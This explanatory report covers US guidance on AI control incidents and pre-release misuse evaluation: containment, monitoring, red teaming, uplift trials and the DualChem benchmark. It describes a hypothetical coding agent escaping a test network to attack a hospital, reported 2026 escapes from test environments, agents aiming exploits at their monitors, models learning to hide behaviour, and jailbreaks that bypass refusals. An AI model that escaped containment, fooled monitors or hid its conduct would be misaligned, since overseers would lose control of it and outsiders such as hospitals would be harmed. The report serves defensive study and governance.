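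The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents (AI systems that can act by themselves in pursuit of a goal) on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA reported that CISA had unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards" particularly in mind. Developers often reduce safeguards when they test for misuse, because they learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every request.

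Suppose a company is testing an unreleased coding agent by having it attack a practice network. During the test, the agent reaches the internet and breaks into a real hospital's network. The ten practices fall into five stages, and each has guidance relevant to that company.

Before the test, the company should give the agent only the access it needs, run it on disposable infrastructure, and let it reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. According to a law-firm analysis in the National Law Review, the company should assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". It should also carry out a structured risk assessment and start the test only if senior leadership accepts the risk.

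**Detect.** The company should define what the agent may do and monitor the model, the surrounding software, the host computers and the network. It can place "canaries", traps that raise an alarm if an agent goes somewhere it should not. It should also attack its own monitors to find weaknesses, since the agent's outputs might contain exploits aimed at them.

Once the company notices the break-in, it should shut the agent down, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent obtained, and keep the model weights and logs for investigators. People should verify the key facts, and the company should cross-check them with models from outside the agent's family.

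To recover, the company should rebuild from versions it trusts and confirm that its controls work before restarting. One suggested check is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls catch it. If the incident happened during training, the company should avoid a fix that teaches the model to hide the behaviour better.

The company should notify the hospital and anyone else whose systems the agent compromised on the way. It should meet its legal reporting duties and is then encouraged to share details with CAISSI and the NSA centre. It should also inform the public where appropriate.

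The document covers testing in much more detail than the earlier guides do. According to CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, it is the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test AI models. It also tells companies to bring in independent outside auditors. But its advice is about how to run evaluations without losing control of the agent. A company could follow these practices whenever it trains the agent, never test the agent for misuse, and so not know how much it could help a criminal.

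### Why "uninstructed" excludes misuse

The practices apply to what NIST, NSA and CISA call an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence), in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise human oversight of the agent or the limits the operator has set. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it.

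The National Law Review analysis distinguishes a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The harm need not involve hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised use of physical machinery. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

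The hospital break-in could do the same damage but be classified differently depending on what prompted it. If the agent attacks the hospital on its own during a test, that is a control incident. If it follows a malicious instruction that someone planted on a web page, the action counts as instructed because an adversarial source directed it. The action also counts as instructed if the agent complies with a user's request to attack the hospital.

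There is a reasonable case for separating the two problems. An agent that ignores its limits needs better containment and monitoring, while one that obeys a criminal may need better refusals, account checks or restrictions on who can use it. Combining the two could have produced vaguer advice on both. The agencies were also writing for companies running tests, where the person giving instructions is usually an employee who doesn't intend harm.

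In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticised the narrow definition for excluding actions caused by prompt injection or by a deliberately corrupted model. The writer also pointed out that the document is mainly for laboratories, though many of the organisations that agents had reached were not training or testing any agents. Mitiga has a commercial interest in companies worrying about this, but the definition as written does exclude these actions.

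The definition could matter beyond the laboratories that choose to follow it. The National Law Review analysis predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, even though the agencies say the practices are not legal guidance. If so, a company could meet the benchmark on containment without testing for misuse, because the practices do not call for such tests.

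### Misuse in NIST's plans for incident response

NIST has considered misuse. At a workshop in May 2026, five months before the practices came out, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). The first, "AI Under Attack", covers incidents in which someone compromises an AI system's security, for instance by prompt injection, data poisoning or model theft. The second, "Misuse or Malfunction", covers incidents in which the system causes harm through its use or failure.

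Raunak and Cihon's examples of misuse are close to the ones that misuse evaluations address. In one, a criminal uses a model to help create a biological weapon. In another, a state uses many accounts with an AI provider to run cyberattacks. In a third, a threat actor trains an uncensored model on the outputs of an existing one, a technique called distillation. This third example is close to both misuse and attacks on AI, because copying a model's abilities this way resembles model theft, which they classify as an attack on AI.

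They planned a separate project for each category. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI, and the other would make recommendations on misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. The October practices cover one part of the second category, agents that act without instructions. Their timing suggests that the escapes from test environments made this part urgent and that guidance on deliberate misuse was left for later.

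Misuse is now on NIST's agenda, at least tentatively. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the May workshop that covers harm from misuse as well as attacks on AI systems. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST intends to update SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a "possible Part B" would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. NIST has set no deadlines.

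Official security guidance has therefore expanded from attacks on AI systems to harm that AI agents cause on their own, and may soon cover harm that people cause with AI. So far, guidance on handling incidents has expanded this way, while the guides on secure development have barely changed. Part B, if NIST writes it, would help a company respond after someone had used its assistant to attack a hospital, but would not necessarily recommend testing before release whether the assistant was capable of the attack.

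## Is a model's usefulness to attackers a software security problem?

Most agencies that write security guidance have treated a model's usefulness to malicious users as separate from software security. This may be because different offices received different assignments, or because a flawed product really is a different problem from a sound product that criminals find useful.

### The comparison with hacking tools and encryption

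On the conventional view, security engineers ask whether someone can turn a product against the people who own or use it. Take a penetration-testing tool, which security staff use to find weak points in their own company's network by breaking into it. If a bug lets an outsider read the passwords the tool collects, the tool has a vulnerability and its maker should fix it. If a criminal uses a bug-free copy to break into a hospital's network, there is nothing to fix, because the tool worked as designed.

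Similarly, a messaging app with strong encryption is working correctly when it hides a gang's plans from the police, and a maker who weakened the encryption to stop the gang would expose everyone else who relies on it. A person can hold this view and still care about the gang's victims. Governments prosecute intruders and control exports of some hacking tools, but they don't call the tools defective.

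The comparison with toolmakers suits open-weight models better than hosted ones. A developer that publishes a model's weights, like the maker of a downloadable tool, may never learn what people do with it. A company that runs a coding assistant on its own computers receives every request and can refuse one or close the account. It therefore has more control over misuse than a toolmaker does, and more reason to find out what its product can do. Even for open-weight models, the comparison shows only that usefulness to criminals is not a flaw. A developer may still have good reason to measure that usefulness before publishing the weights.

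### How NIST defines a vulnerability

The SSDF's broad use of "vulnerability" includes mistaken assumptions about whom to trust. In the draft of version 1.2, Booth and colleagues cite an older NIST report for this. In that report, LeMay, Scarfone and Mell (2012), in *The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)*, divided vulnerabilities into three categories:

- software flaws, which are unintended errors in design or code;
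- security configuration issues, where a setting weakens the software's security;
- software feature misuse, where a useful feature "also provides an avenue to compromise the security of a system".

Read literally, the definition of feature misuse could cover the attack on the hospital. The assistant's skill at finding flaws is a feature that gives a criminal a way to compromise a system. The definition refers to "a system", which need not be the one with the feature. LeMay and colleagues trace these vulnerabilities to trust assumptions, which designers often make without noticing. For instance, the designers of an e-mail program that displays clickable links assumed that nobody would receive and click on a malicious one. A coding assistant's designers might likewise assume that anyone who asks for an attack program has permission to test the network.

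The report's examples suggest a narrower meaning. One is the Address Resolution Protocol, which devices on a local network use to find each other. The protocol accepts every reply without checking it, so an attacker can send false ones and intercept or block traffic. In another, a user of a messaging program accepts a malicious file because it seems to come from a friend. In these cases and the e-mail case, the attacker uses a feature to harm someone who relies on it, whereas the hospital does not use the coding assistant.

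The scoring method also fits the hospital case badly. LeMay and colleagues count only direct effects, so they count the arrival of a malicious file on the user's computer but not the damage the file may do when it runs. By that rule, an assistant that writes an attack program and hands it to a criminal has no direct effect on the hospital. An assistant that runs the attack itself is harder to classify, because its own commands reach the hospital's network.

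The best reading of NIST's definition therefore excludes misuse, though the case is less clear than the comparison with hacking tools suggests. LeMay and colleagues call software flaws "purely negative", while feature misuse comes with the benefits of the feature and never disappears entirely. They advise organisations to measure how easily someone could exploit a feature and how much harm would follow. An organisation can then add protection, such as virus scanning for attachments, or turn off a feature whose risks outweigh its benefits. A developer deciding what its assistant should refuse faces a similar choice and needs similar information.

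### Abuse cases and foreseeable misuse

Secure design already has a technique for thinking about hostile users. Software teams write "use cases", which describe how a customer will use a product. An "abuse case" describes how someone could use it to cause harm. John McDermott and Chris Fox, who proposed the technique in 1999, included harm to the system, to anyone taking part in the interaction, and to anyone with a stake in the system. A team building a coding assistant could write an abuse case about a user who wants to break into a hospital's computers. The original definition covers this only if the hospital counts as having a stake in a product it has never used. Teams also usually write abuse cases to work out how to protect their own product.

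Product-safety law also covers more than intended use. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use in a way not intended in the instructions but which may result from readily predictable human behaviour. A typical example is a worker removing a guard to clear a jam. The manufacturer must allow for this kind of haste or carelessness, which mostly endangers the worker and people nearby. The term fits less well when someone buys a machine to hurt people.

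The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products, also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A criminal's use of a coding assistant could fit this definition because it is foreseeable. But the Act mainly uses the term in rules that require manufacturers to tell users about foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks. Such a warning would not protect a hospital from a user who intends to attack it.

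The Act does protect outsiders in one way, by requiring manufacturers to minimise the harm their products do to the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. A camera that criminals could easily hijack and use to flood a hospital's website with traffic would raise a problem under this rule. Neither provision clearly requires a manufacturer to measure how much its product would help a user plan a break-in.

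Engineering and product law therefore already address harmful use, and a standards body would have precedent for including it. But these precedents mostly concern careless users or attacks on the product, so they do not settle whether a security standard should cover deliberate misuse against outsiders.

### Two meanings of "security"

Part of the dispute is over what "safety" and "security" mean. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security as protecting the system from malicious people. By these definitions, the attack on the hospital is a safety problem.

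They also distinguish safety from security by the cause of harm. Safety specialists have mostly worked on accidents, and security specialists on deliberate attacks. By that division, the hospital attack is a security problem because somebody intends it. Nuclear treaties have followed this division, using "safety" for accidents and "security" for people who want to cause harm. AI researchers disagree on the terms, with some placing security problems within AI safety and others treating safety as part of security.

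Misuse has a victim outside the system, like a safety problem, and an intelligent opponent, like a security problem. Qi and colleagues point out that a failure that would happen by chance once in a million times may happen every time if an attacker controls the trigger. A coding assistant that refuses 999 out of 1,000 requests to attack a network has a good record if the requests are accidental, but a criminal who finds the wording that works can reuse and share it. Misuse testers therefore need to look for the worst case, as security testers do, whichever document requires the testing.

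Qi and colleagues worry that important risks will go unexamined when people use the same words differently. In their example, academics call for "AI safety" rules, meaning to include security, while policymakers use a narrower definition that leaves it out. NIST's AI profile has the opposite gap, since it covers security but not misuse. Qi and colleagues recommend that risk management as a whole explicitly include both safety and security. That is a good argument for making sure someone tests for misuse, but it doesn't follow that every security standard has to cover it.

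### Does bypassing a safeguard breach security?

If a developer trains its assistant to refuse requests for attack programs, the refusal is a control. When a user gets around it, for instance by rewording the request, AI researchers call this "jailbreaking", and security engineers ordinarily treat such a bypass as a failure.

Qi and colleagues apply this reasoning to the familiar example of someone asking a model how to build a bomb. They argue that, from a security perspective, the guardrail is a critical property of the system and breaking it is a failure in itself. This is their reply to critics of jailbreaking research, who say that the model's answers are naive and impractical, so the jailbreak does no real harm. They add that studying such failures now will help developers control more powerful models, whose answers could be more dangerous.

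NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) leaves room to treat a model's usefulness to attackers as a security problem. Under the SSDF, companies identify security requirements for their software and test whether the software meets them. A company that lists "refuses to help attack networks" among those requirements would have to test whether its model refuses, even if NIST never added the word "misuse" to the framework.

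Misusing a model can be a security problem even when the user has not broken into anything. An employee who uses a valid login to open payroll files that are off limits has still breached security. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes "unauthorized access", such as an intrusion, from "unauthorized use", in which a person misuses access that the developer legitimately gave them. Its examples of unauthorized use are jailbreaking and violating the terms of service.

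A more serious weakness is that the argument applies only to safeguards that exist. If a company never trained its assistant to refuse anything, users have no control to defeat, so the most careless developer has the least to test. Testing refusals also does not show how good the assistant is at attacking networks, since a user might get past every safeguard and receive useless advice. The argument supports including safeguard tests in a security standard, but these are only part of a misuse evaluation.

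### What would a thief gain from the weights?

Under task PS.1.3, Booth and colleagues recommend "risk-proportionate cybersecurity practices around model weights". To judge what is proportionate, a company needs some idea of what a thief could do with the weights, because a model that can break into hospital computer systems needs more protection than one that can only write poetry.

In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before training a model. These identify who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks that would lead to harm, and how the model could help with each task. Developers then estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, and how much theft of the model would add to the risk. The Institute suggests judging the likelihood of theft partly by how well the developer follows cybersecurity guidance, including the SSDF. A developer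 could therefore use the SSDF to estimate the chance of theft and AI 800-1 to estimate the consequences.

A company may have commercial reasons to protect a model's weights well, regardless of how useful the model would be to attackers. Training may have been expensive, and a competitor may want a copy. But commercial value is an unreliable guide to how much protection the weights need, because a model that was cheap to train might still be dangerous.

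The other reply is that a rough estimate of capability would be enough. Weights need protection as soon as they exist, so an evaluation shortly before release comes too late to guide protection during training. The Institute recommends forecasting a new model's abilities from "proxy models" (deployed models with similar capabilities). If a company's previous assistant could find serious flaws in networks, the company can assume that a larger successor will too, and protect it accordingly. Overestimating the danger would waste some money on security but would not leave the weights exposed.

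This reply is largely right about where to start, but it is less convincing if the company never checks the estimate. The Institute warns that training data, computation and model size are imprecise guides to what a model can do, and suggests measuring more often during development when a forecast is uncertain. PS.1.3 therefore gives developers a reason to do some capability testing, though it does not require a full evaluation before release.

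The argument from theft does not justify testing safeguards such as filters and account monitoring, because a thief can run the model without them. It also does not apply to published weights, although a developer that plans to publish them may most need to know what strangers could do with the model.

### Deciding which models are dual-use

The AI profile's title refers to dual-use foundation models, and a model counts as dual-use because of its dangerous capabilities, whatever its safeguards. Deciding whether a model is dual-use therefore already requires some assessment of its potential for misuse. Showing that the model refuses dangerous requests isn't enough, because the developer has to consider what it could do without those refusals and what it could do after further training.

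This does not help much with the AI profile itself, because none of the profile's tasks applies only to dual-use models. A company can follow all of them without deciding whether its coding assistant is a dual-use model.

The argument would matter more for a binding rule limited to dual-use models, because a company would need to know whether the rule applied to it. But a rough estimate might be enough here too, as with the computation threshold in Executive Order 14110. Such a threshold will include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but it lets lawmakers define which companies a rule covers without first requiring a misuse evaluation from each.

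### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

The case for misuse evaluation assumes that developers can learn something important about misuse by examining a model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes sense only for a particular use and setting. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

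Phishing e-mails are their clearest example. A phishing e-mail may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to a malicious page. A model that writes the message has no access to the page, so it can't distinguish phishing from ordinary office mail and would have to refuse to write any e-mails in order to refuse all phishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the harder steps are getting materials, growing cells safely and spreading the result. Most questions a terrorist would ask are general questions about biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They argue that even a model that stated only facts could help with disinformation, because a propagandist could add the misleading context later. They cite research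 in which true but misleading information contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

The strongest argument against treating misuse as a flaw in a model is that the harm may occur outside the model. If a phishing message does its harm through the page it links to, the developer has nothing in the model to repair. Spam filters and lists of malicious addresses would do more good, and they work whether a person or a model wrote the message. A hosting company can also review an account's whole history, which reveals more about a user's intentions than any single request.

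The argument is weaker for some kinds of misuse, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. A request to break into a named hospital falls between those images and an office e-mail. It looks suspicious, but the user may be a security tester hired by the hospital, and an attacker may split the job into small requests that look like routine programming.

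In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute agrees that the risk of misuse depends on attackers' motives and resources, how companies build models into products, and society's defences, as well as on the model itself. Existing controls on dangerous materials may matter more than anything the model does. The Institute still recommends testing models before deployment, so the dispute is mostly about what people can conclude from such tests.

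Narayanan and Kapoor still support testing by developers. They say testers should find out what new abilities a model gives attackers, rather than whether it can be misused, since any model can be. If a model can automate a whole cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces, defenders need early warning. They want outside testers to lead this work, because a developer that discovers a danger it cannot remove would have to admit to knowingly releasing a model useful for attacks.

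Six months later, Narayanan, Kapoor and two colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2024) took this argument to NIST in comments on the first draft of AI 800-1. They asked for more capability testing, including tests of AI agents that carry out attacks. They also wanted developers to give maintainers of critical software early access, so that maintainers could find and fix flaws first. Where a model added little to existing dangers, the group suggested considering such preparation as an alternative to delaying release.

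According to the comments, a single test of a model may not be enough, because better software around the model, or more computation per task, may improve its attacks as much as a new generation of models would. Estimates of marginal risk also go out of date quickly. In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated detection of software flaws. That finding predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, and it needs rechecking before anyone applies it to current models.

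In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) accepted many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejected their general rule. He argued that some protections make sense in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, so developers have to decide case by case. This reply is modest and consistent with the exceptions Narayanan and Kapoor allow.

A better reply is that the severity of conventional software vulnerabilities depends on their surroundings too. LeMay and colleagues gave the Address Resolution Protocol weakness a base score of 4.8 out of 10. The score fell to 3.7 once they allowed for the rarity of attacks and the limited remedies available. It rose to 5.4 for a hypothetical organisation where the weakness was widespread, nobody had applied a remedy, and accurate data mattered a great deal. The base score was still useful, even though it had to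 be adjusted for these conditions.

A misuse evaluation could start similarly, by measuring how well an assistant attacks a practice network. Testers would then adjust the result for who could use the assistant, what tools those people already have, and how well hospitals defend themselves. These adjustments would involve much more guesswork than those for a network protocol. A security standard could reasonably require a developer to make the measurement and explain the adjustments, but the developer could not use the result to certify that the model was safe everywhere.

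## How is a pre-release misuse evaluation carried out?

To find out whether its coding assistant could help someone attack a hospital, a developer has to decide which attackers to worry about and learn what they can already do. It then tests the model and its safeguards and decides whether to release it. The most detailed official American advice on these steps is AI 800-1, the draft guidelines on misuse from NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft, published in July 2024. The second draft, from January 2025, added an overview of test methods and long appendices on cyber, chemical and biological misuse.

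### The seven objectives

The Institute sets developers seven objectives:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before developing it.
2. Plan which safeguards each dangerous capability would call for.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if theft would add to the risk.
4. Measure the misuse risk of the planned release.
5. Mitigate that risk before release.
6. Monitor for misuse afterwards and respond to it.
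7. Disclose how the company manages misuse risk.

Each objective comes with practices, recommendations for carrying them out, and a list of records that would show whether the developer did the work. For a capability test, these records include the tasks, the results, and enough detail about the method for someone else to repeat the test. A developer can use other practices if it explains why they work at least as well.

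Most of the testing falls under the fourth objective, but the results mean little without the first two. A high score on a hacking test shows only that the model does well on such tests. To learn whether the model puts hospitals in more danger, a company also has to know who would use that skill and what is currently stopping them.

### Choosing a threat to test for

Suppose a company is planning a new version of its coding assistant. Before training it, the company looks at similar models on the market, including how often people have misused them and whether their safeguards worked. It then writes threat profiles. In the cyber appendix, the Institute suggests grouping attackers by motive and skill, because no company can predict what each criminal will do. An extortion gang and a foreign intelligence service might use the same capability differently, so the company may need a profile for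 each.

For the hospital, the profile might describe a gang that wants a ransom and relies on other people's hacking tools. The company lists the stages of such an attack, using the public catalogues of attackers' methods that defenders already maintain. It looks for bottlenecks, meaning the stages that hold the gang back because they take a lot of time or uncommon skill. A model could ease these in three ways:

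- **Automation:** the gang carries out more attacks because the model does time-consuming work.
- **Attainment:** more of its attacks succeed, for instance because it can now use techniques that were too expensive.
- **Accessibility:** people who lacked the skill to attack a hospital can now do so.

The profile should also cover how reliable the model would have to be, because a success rate of 10 per cent could be alarming in one scenario and much less worrying in another. An attacker who can try an idea many times on a private copy of some software can tolerate a model that is usually wrong, whereas one facing a closely monitored network may get only one attempt.

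Companies can write much of a cyber profile from public information. For chemical and biological weapons, the Institute expects companies to depend more on the government, which has sensitive information about who might attempt an attack and how.

### Marginal risk and the need for a baseline

Because the guidelines cover only marginal risk, the company has to estimate how much harm would occur without the model. For common kinds of cyberattack, the Institute suggests starting with their current annual cost, including lost business and spending on defence.

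The cyber appendix gives a simple example in which a model completely automates a task that takes up 20 per cent of the time an attacker spends on each operation. Each operation now takes 80 per cent as long, so the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion to the number of operations, the model's marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline harm. If such attacks had been costing hospitals $400 million a year, the model would add $100 million a year.

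The real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The extra targets might be harder to break into, which would make the increase smaller, or cheaper attacks might attract new criminals and make it larger. For rare disasters, the Institute suggests multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood. If an attack would cost $10 billion and the model raised its yearly probability from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, the added risk would be $50 million a year. Nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of a rare event, so the estimate would depend mostly on expert judgement.

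Tests can replace some of this guesswork, but they also need a baseline. If 12 out of 40 inexperienced people break into a practice network with the assistant's help, the company can't tell how much the assistant helped without testing a similar group that has only a search engine and ordinary tools. The assistant has made little difference if 11 out of 40 people in that group also succeed, but a large difference if only one does.

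The developer also has to choose what the second group may use. The Institute recommends taking account of tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models. This makes sense for a single release, because withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is freely available. But if every developer compares its model with the latest competitor, each release may appear to add little danger even as the total grows substantially. A developer could guard against this by also reporting how people perform without any AI.

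### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a standard way of scoring the answers. It is cheap to run and can cover hundreds of topics. The Institute suggests starting with cheap tests like these and moving to more expensive ones if the results are unclear or suggest a danger.

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out dangers. A model that can't find security flaws in short pieces of code probably can't find them in a hospital's software. A high score is harder to interpret, because someone may need much more than correct answers to carry out an attack. In biology, benchmarks are becoming less useful even for ruling out dangers, because leading models often match experts on the easier tasks.

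A model may also score well because it saw the answers during training. In comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave the example of a model that memorises the questions in a benchmark on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction, but has no generally useful knowledge of weapons. They asked NIST to recommend that developers validate their tests, for instance against uplift trials.

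For the coding assistant, the company can use practical tasks as well as questions. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, so a program can score the attempt. The practice systems are smaller and tidier than real ones, and their designers make sure the exercises can be solved. The Institute therefore advises using them mainly to compare a model with other models or with human experts. If the new assistant does worse than models already on sale, it is probably not much better than them at finding real flaws. A simulated network gives more direct evidence about attacks with several stages.

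Testers also have to work hard to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call "elicitation". A company that tests its assistant with a vague prompt and no tools may conclude that it is harmless, when criminals who try harder could misuse it. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked for tests of models both on their own and with the tools and supporting software that users would have. The second draft says that testers should give the model the tools a human expert would use, try out different prompts on a separate set of practice tasks, and allow for improvements that users will discover after release.

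### What DualChem measured

The testing company Scale AI developed DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with CAISSI and released it soon after the centre took its current name. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the two had announced their partnership in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry. Experts selected the 600 questions, which cover areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them.

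Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which a model can often recognise from the wording, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous. For example, a question might be about how to synthesise a protein, a process a chemist could use to make either a helpful or a harmful material.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They answered roughly 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how serious a question's dual-use risk was often differed from those of experts. Models usually answered a question even when they identified it as one that might be dual-use. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although they had expected one.

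The result on refusals is the more useful one, because a developer that relies on its model to weigh risks against benefits should worry if the model's refusals are unrelated to either. Answering a dual-use question isn't necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask how to make a protein have a good reason.

The accuracy figures are less useful to a developer assessing misuse. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But calculating uplift requires knowing how novices do without the model, which the reported results don't include. A model that scores 67 per cent would greatly help people who score 20 per cent alone, but would be much less help to people who score 60 per cent. It also gets a third of the answers wrong, and a novice may not be able to tell which ones.

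Scale kept the questions private so that developers couldn't train models on them. The scores are more credible because the models hadn't seen the questions, but they are also harder for outsiders to check. The figures are Scale's own, and its business is building evaluations.

### Expert red teaming

Expert red teaming can reveal capabilities that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. Specialists question the model freely, as a malicious user might, and follow up anything that looks promising. For the hospital scenario, the company might ask experienced penetration testers to use the assistant against a practice network. They could find that it is unexpectedly good at a stage of the attack that no benchmark covers. The Institute also recommends having specialists judge whether the model's answers to set tasks are accurate and would work in practice.

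Expert red teaming may overestimate what an amateur could do with a model, because experts bring their own knowledge. A penetration tester, for example, can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Methods for separating the expert's contribution from the model's are still immature. Experts may also disagree about whether an answer is dangerous or useless, though a common scoring guide helps. Expert red teaming is good for discovering dangers, but these problems make it a poor way to rank models or measure uplift.

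In its comments on the second draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, asked for more emphasis on independent experts, who have less stake in the result than employees do. It also wanted social scientists involved, because a threat profile depends on how criminals behave as well as on what a model can do.

### Controlled uplift trials

An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, while benchmarks and expert opinion give only indirect evidence. Researchers give some participants the model and compare their performance with that of a control group without it. To study the hospital scenario, they could recruit people about as skilled as the gang in the threat profile and ask both groups to work through the stages of an attack on a practice network.

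The Institute's advice on design comes from the chemical and biological appendix, but most of it applies here too. Researchers should measure participants' skills with a preliminary test, since people are unreliable judges of their own ability. They should give the group using the model time to learn how to use it, and prevent the groups from sharing information. They should record speed and success rates as well as whether people finish. They should look closely at the best performers, because a model could make a few people much more dangerous while hardly changing the average.

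The trial has to be large enough to rule out a worrying effect. Suppose each group has ten people, and three succeed with the assistant while two succeed without it. The assistant might have made no difference, or it might have greatly increased the chance of success, so the company could not conclude from the lack of a clear effect that the assistant was safe.

In biology, trials range from computer tasks to planning a whole operation on paper to laboratory work. Laboratory trials provide the most reliable evidence about physical skills, but they are expensive and slow. They also usually require a safe substitute, such as a harmless virus that is technically similar to a dangerous one. The researchers then have to argue that success with the substitute would carry over to the dangerous agent.

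A small developer may not be able to afford any of this. The Institute suggests that such a developer compare its model with one that has already been through a trial. If the new model does much worse on related questions than a model whose risks are well understood, that is some evidence that the new model's risk is manageable.

### Tests of safeguards

A safeguard test checks whether a malicious user could get the released product to use the capabilities that the tests above measure. The company gives a red team a specific goal, such as getting the assistant to help with a particular stage of an attack on a practice network, and measures how often the team succeeds.

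The Institute wants the red team to know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and to have incentives to succeed. If the team has less time or money than a real attacker, the company can compensate by giving it an easier task or more access to the model. The company should also consider waiving its terms of service and any legal liability for testers, so that they can behave as attackers would.

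It helps to test the model without safeguards, then with them, and then inside the finished product. If the red team gets equally far each time, the safeguards add very little protection. If it succeeds only against the unprotected model, the company has evidence that the safeguards work against a team with that much skill and time. The company still doesn't know what a larger group would achieve in six months, or what will happen once somebody publishes a successful method.

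The developer of an open-weight model has to assume that attackers can change it. Users can remove the safety measures from such models, as Schuett and colleagues note, so testing whether the original version refuses a request gives little evidence of what people will be able to do with a modified copy. The developer needs to have its own staff try to remove the refusals, then test the resulting version.

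### From test results to a release decision

If the trial shows that the assistant, with its protections removed, helps inexperienced people complete several more stages of an attack, and a red team gets past the assistant's refusals within a few days, the company has to reduce the risk or change its plans.

Training the assistant to refuse more requests would help with obvious attacks. But a criminal can pose as a programmer who wants to fix a flaw, and the Institute concedes that developers may be unable to block all such requests without also blocking legitimate work. It suggests combining refusals with other measures, such as requiring accounts and monitoring them for suspicious patterns over time, though monitoring can also wrongly flag a security researcher as a criminal.

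The company could also release the assistant in stages, starting with verified security teams and software makers so that they can fix flaws first. This works only if people install the fixes, and many organisations are slow to do so. Some old systems no longer receive updates, so a hospital that depends on one would gain little from a staged release.

After adding safeguards, the company should test again and estimate the risk that remains, called the "residual risk". It should leave a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after the tests end. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. If the risk is still too high, the company should consider a more limited release, further safeguards or a delay. In serious cases, it may need to delay development as well. Publishing the weights requires the most caution because the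 company could not recall them if its estimate proved wrong.

The Institute lets each organisation decide how much residual risk to accept, based on its own "risk tolerance", which may reflect its legal obligations. The organisation should record why it considered the risk acceptable, but two organisations with identical test results could follow the guidelines and make opposite decisions. This flexibility suits voluntary advice, but a binding rule based on the same text would need either a limit on acceptable risk or someone with the authority to reject an organisation's reasoning.

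After release, the company should watch for misuse, give people a way to report it, and protect outside researchers who test the model in good faith. It should use what it learns to correct its earlier estimates. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank, proposed that companies also study which misuse their detection systems miss and why.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

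NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) also covers testing before release. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST issued the final version of the profile on 26 July 2024, the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1. It is a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk and covers a dozen kinds of risk, including help with weapons, false answers, bias and loss of privacy.

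In the profile, NIST warns that existing tests may be unsystematic or may not match the conditions in which people will use a system. For example, a model that passes a professional exam written for humans isn't necessarily reliable in that profession. NIST also discusses user feedback and red teaming by both experts and the public. A developer can use this advice to plan a broad testing programme, but AI 800-1 has much more on measuring how far a model would help an attacker.

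### What commenters wanted changed

Some comments concerned which models and dangers AI 800-1 should cover. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the definition's criteria for size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time. It was hard to determine what counted as high performance at dangerous tasks under the definition, and they worried that cautious companies would apply the guidelines to harmless models.

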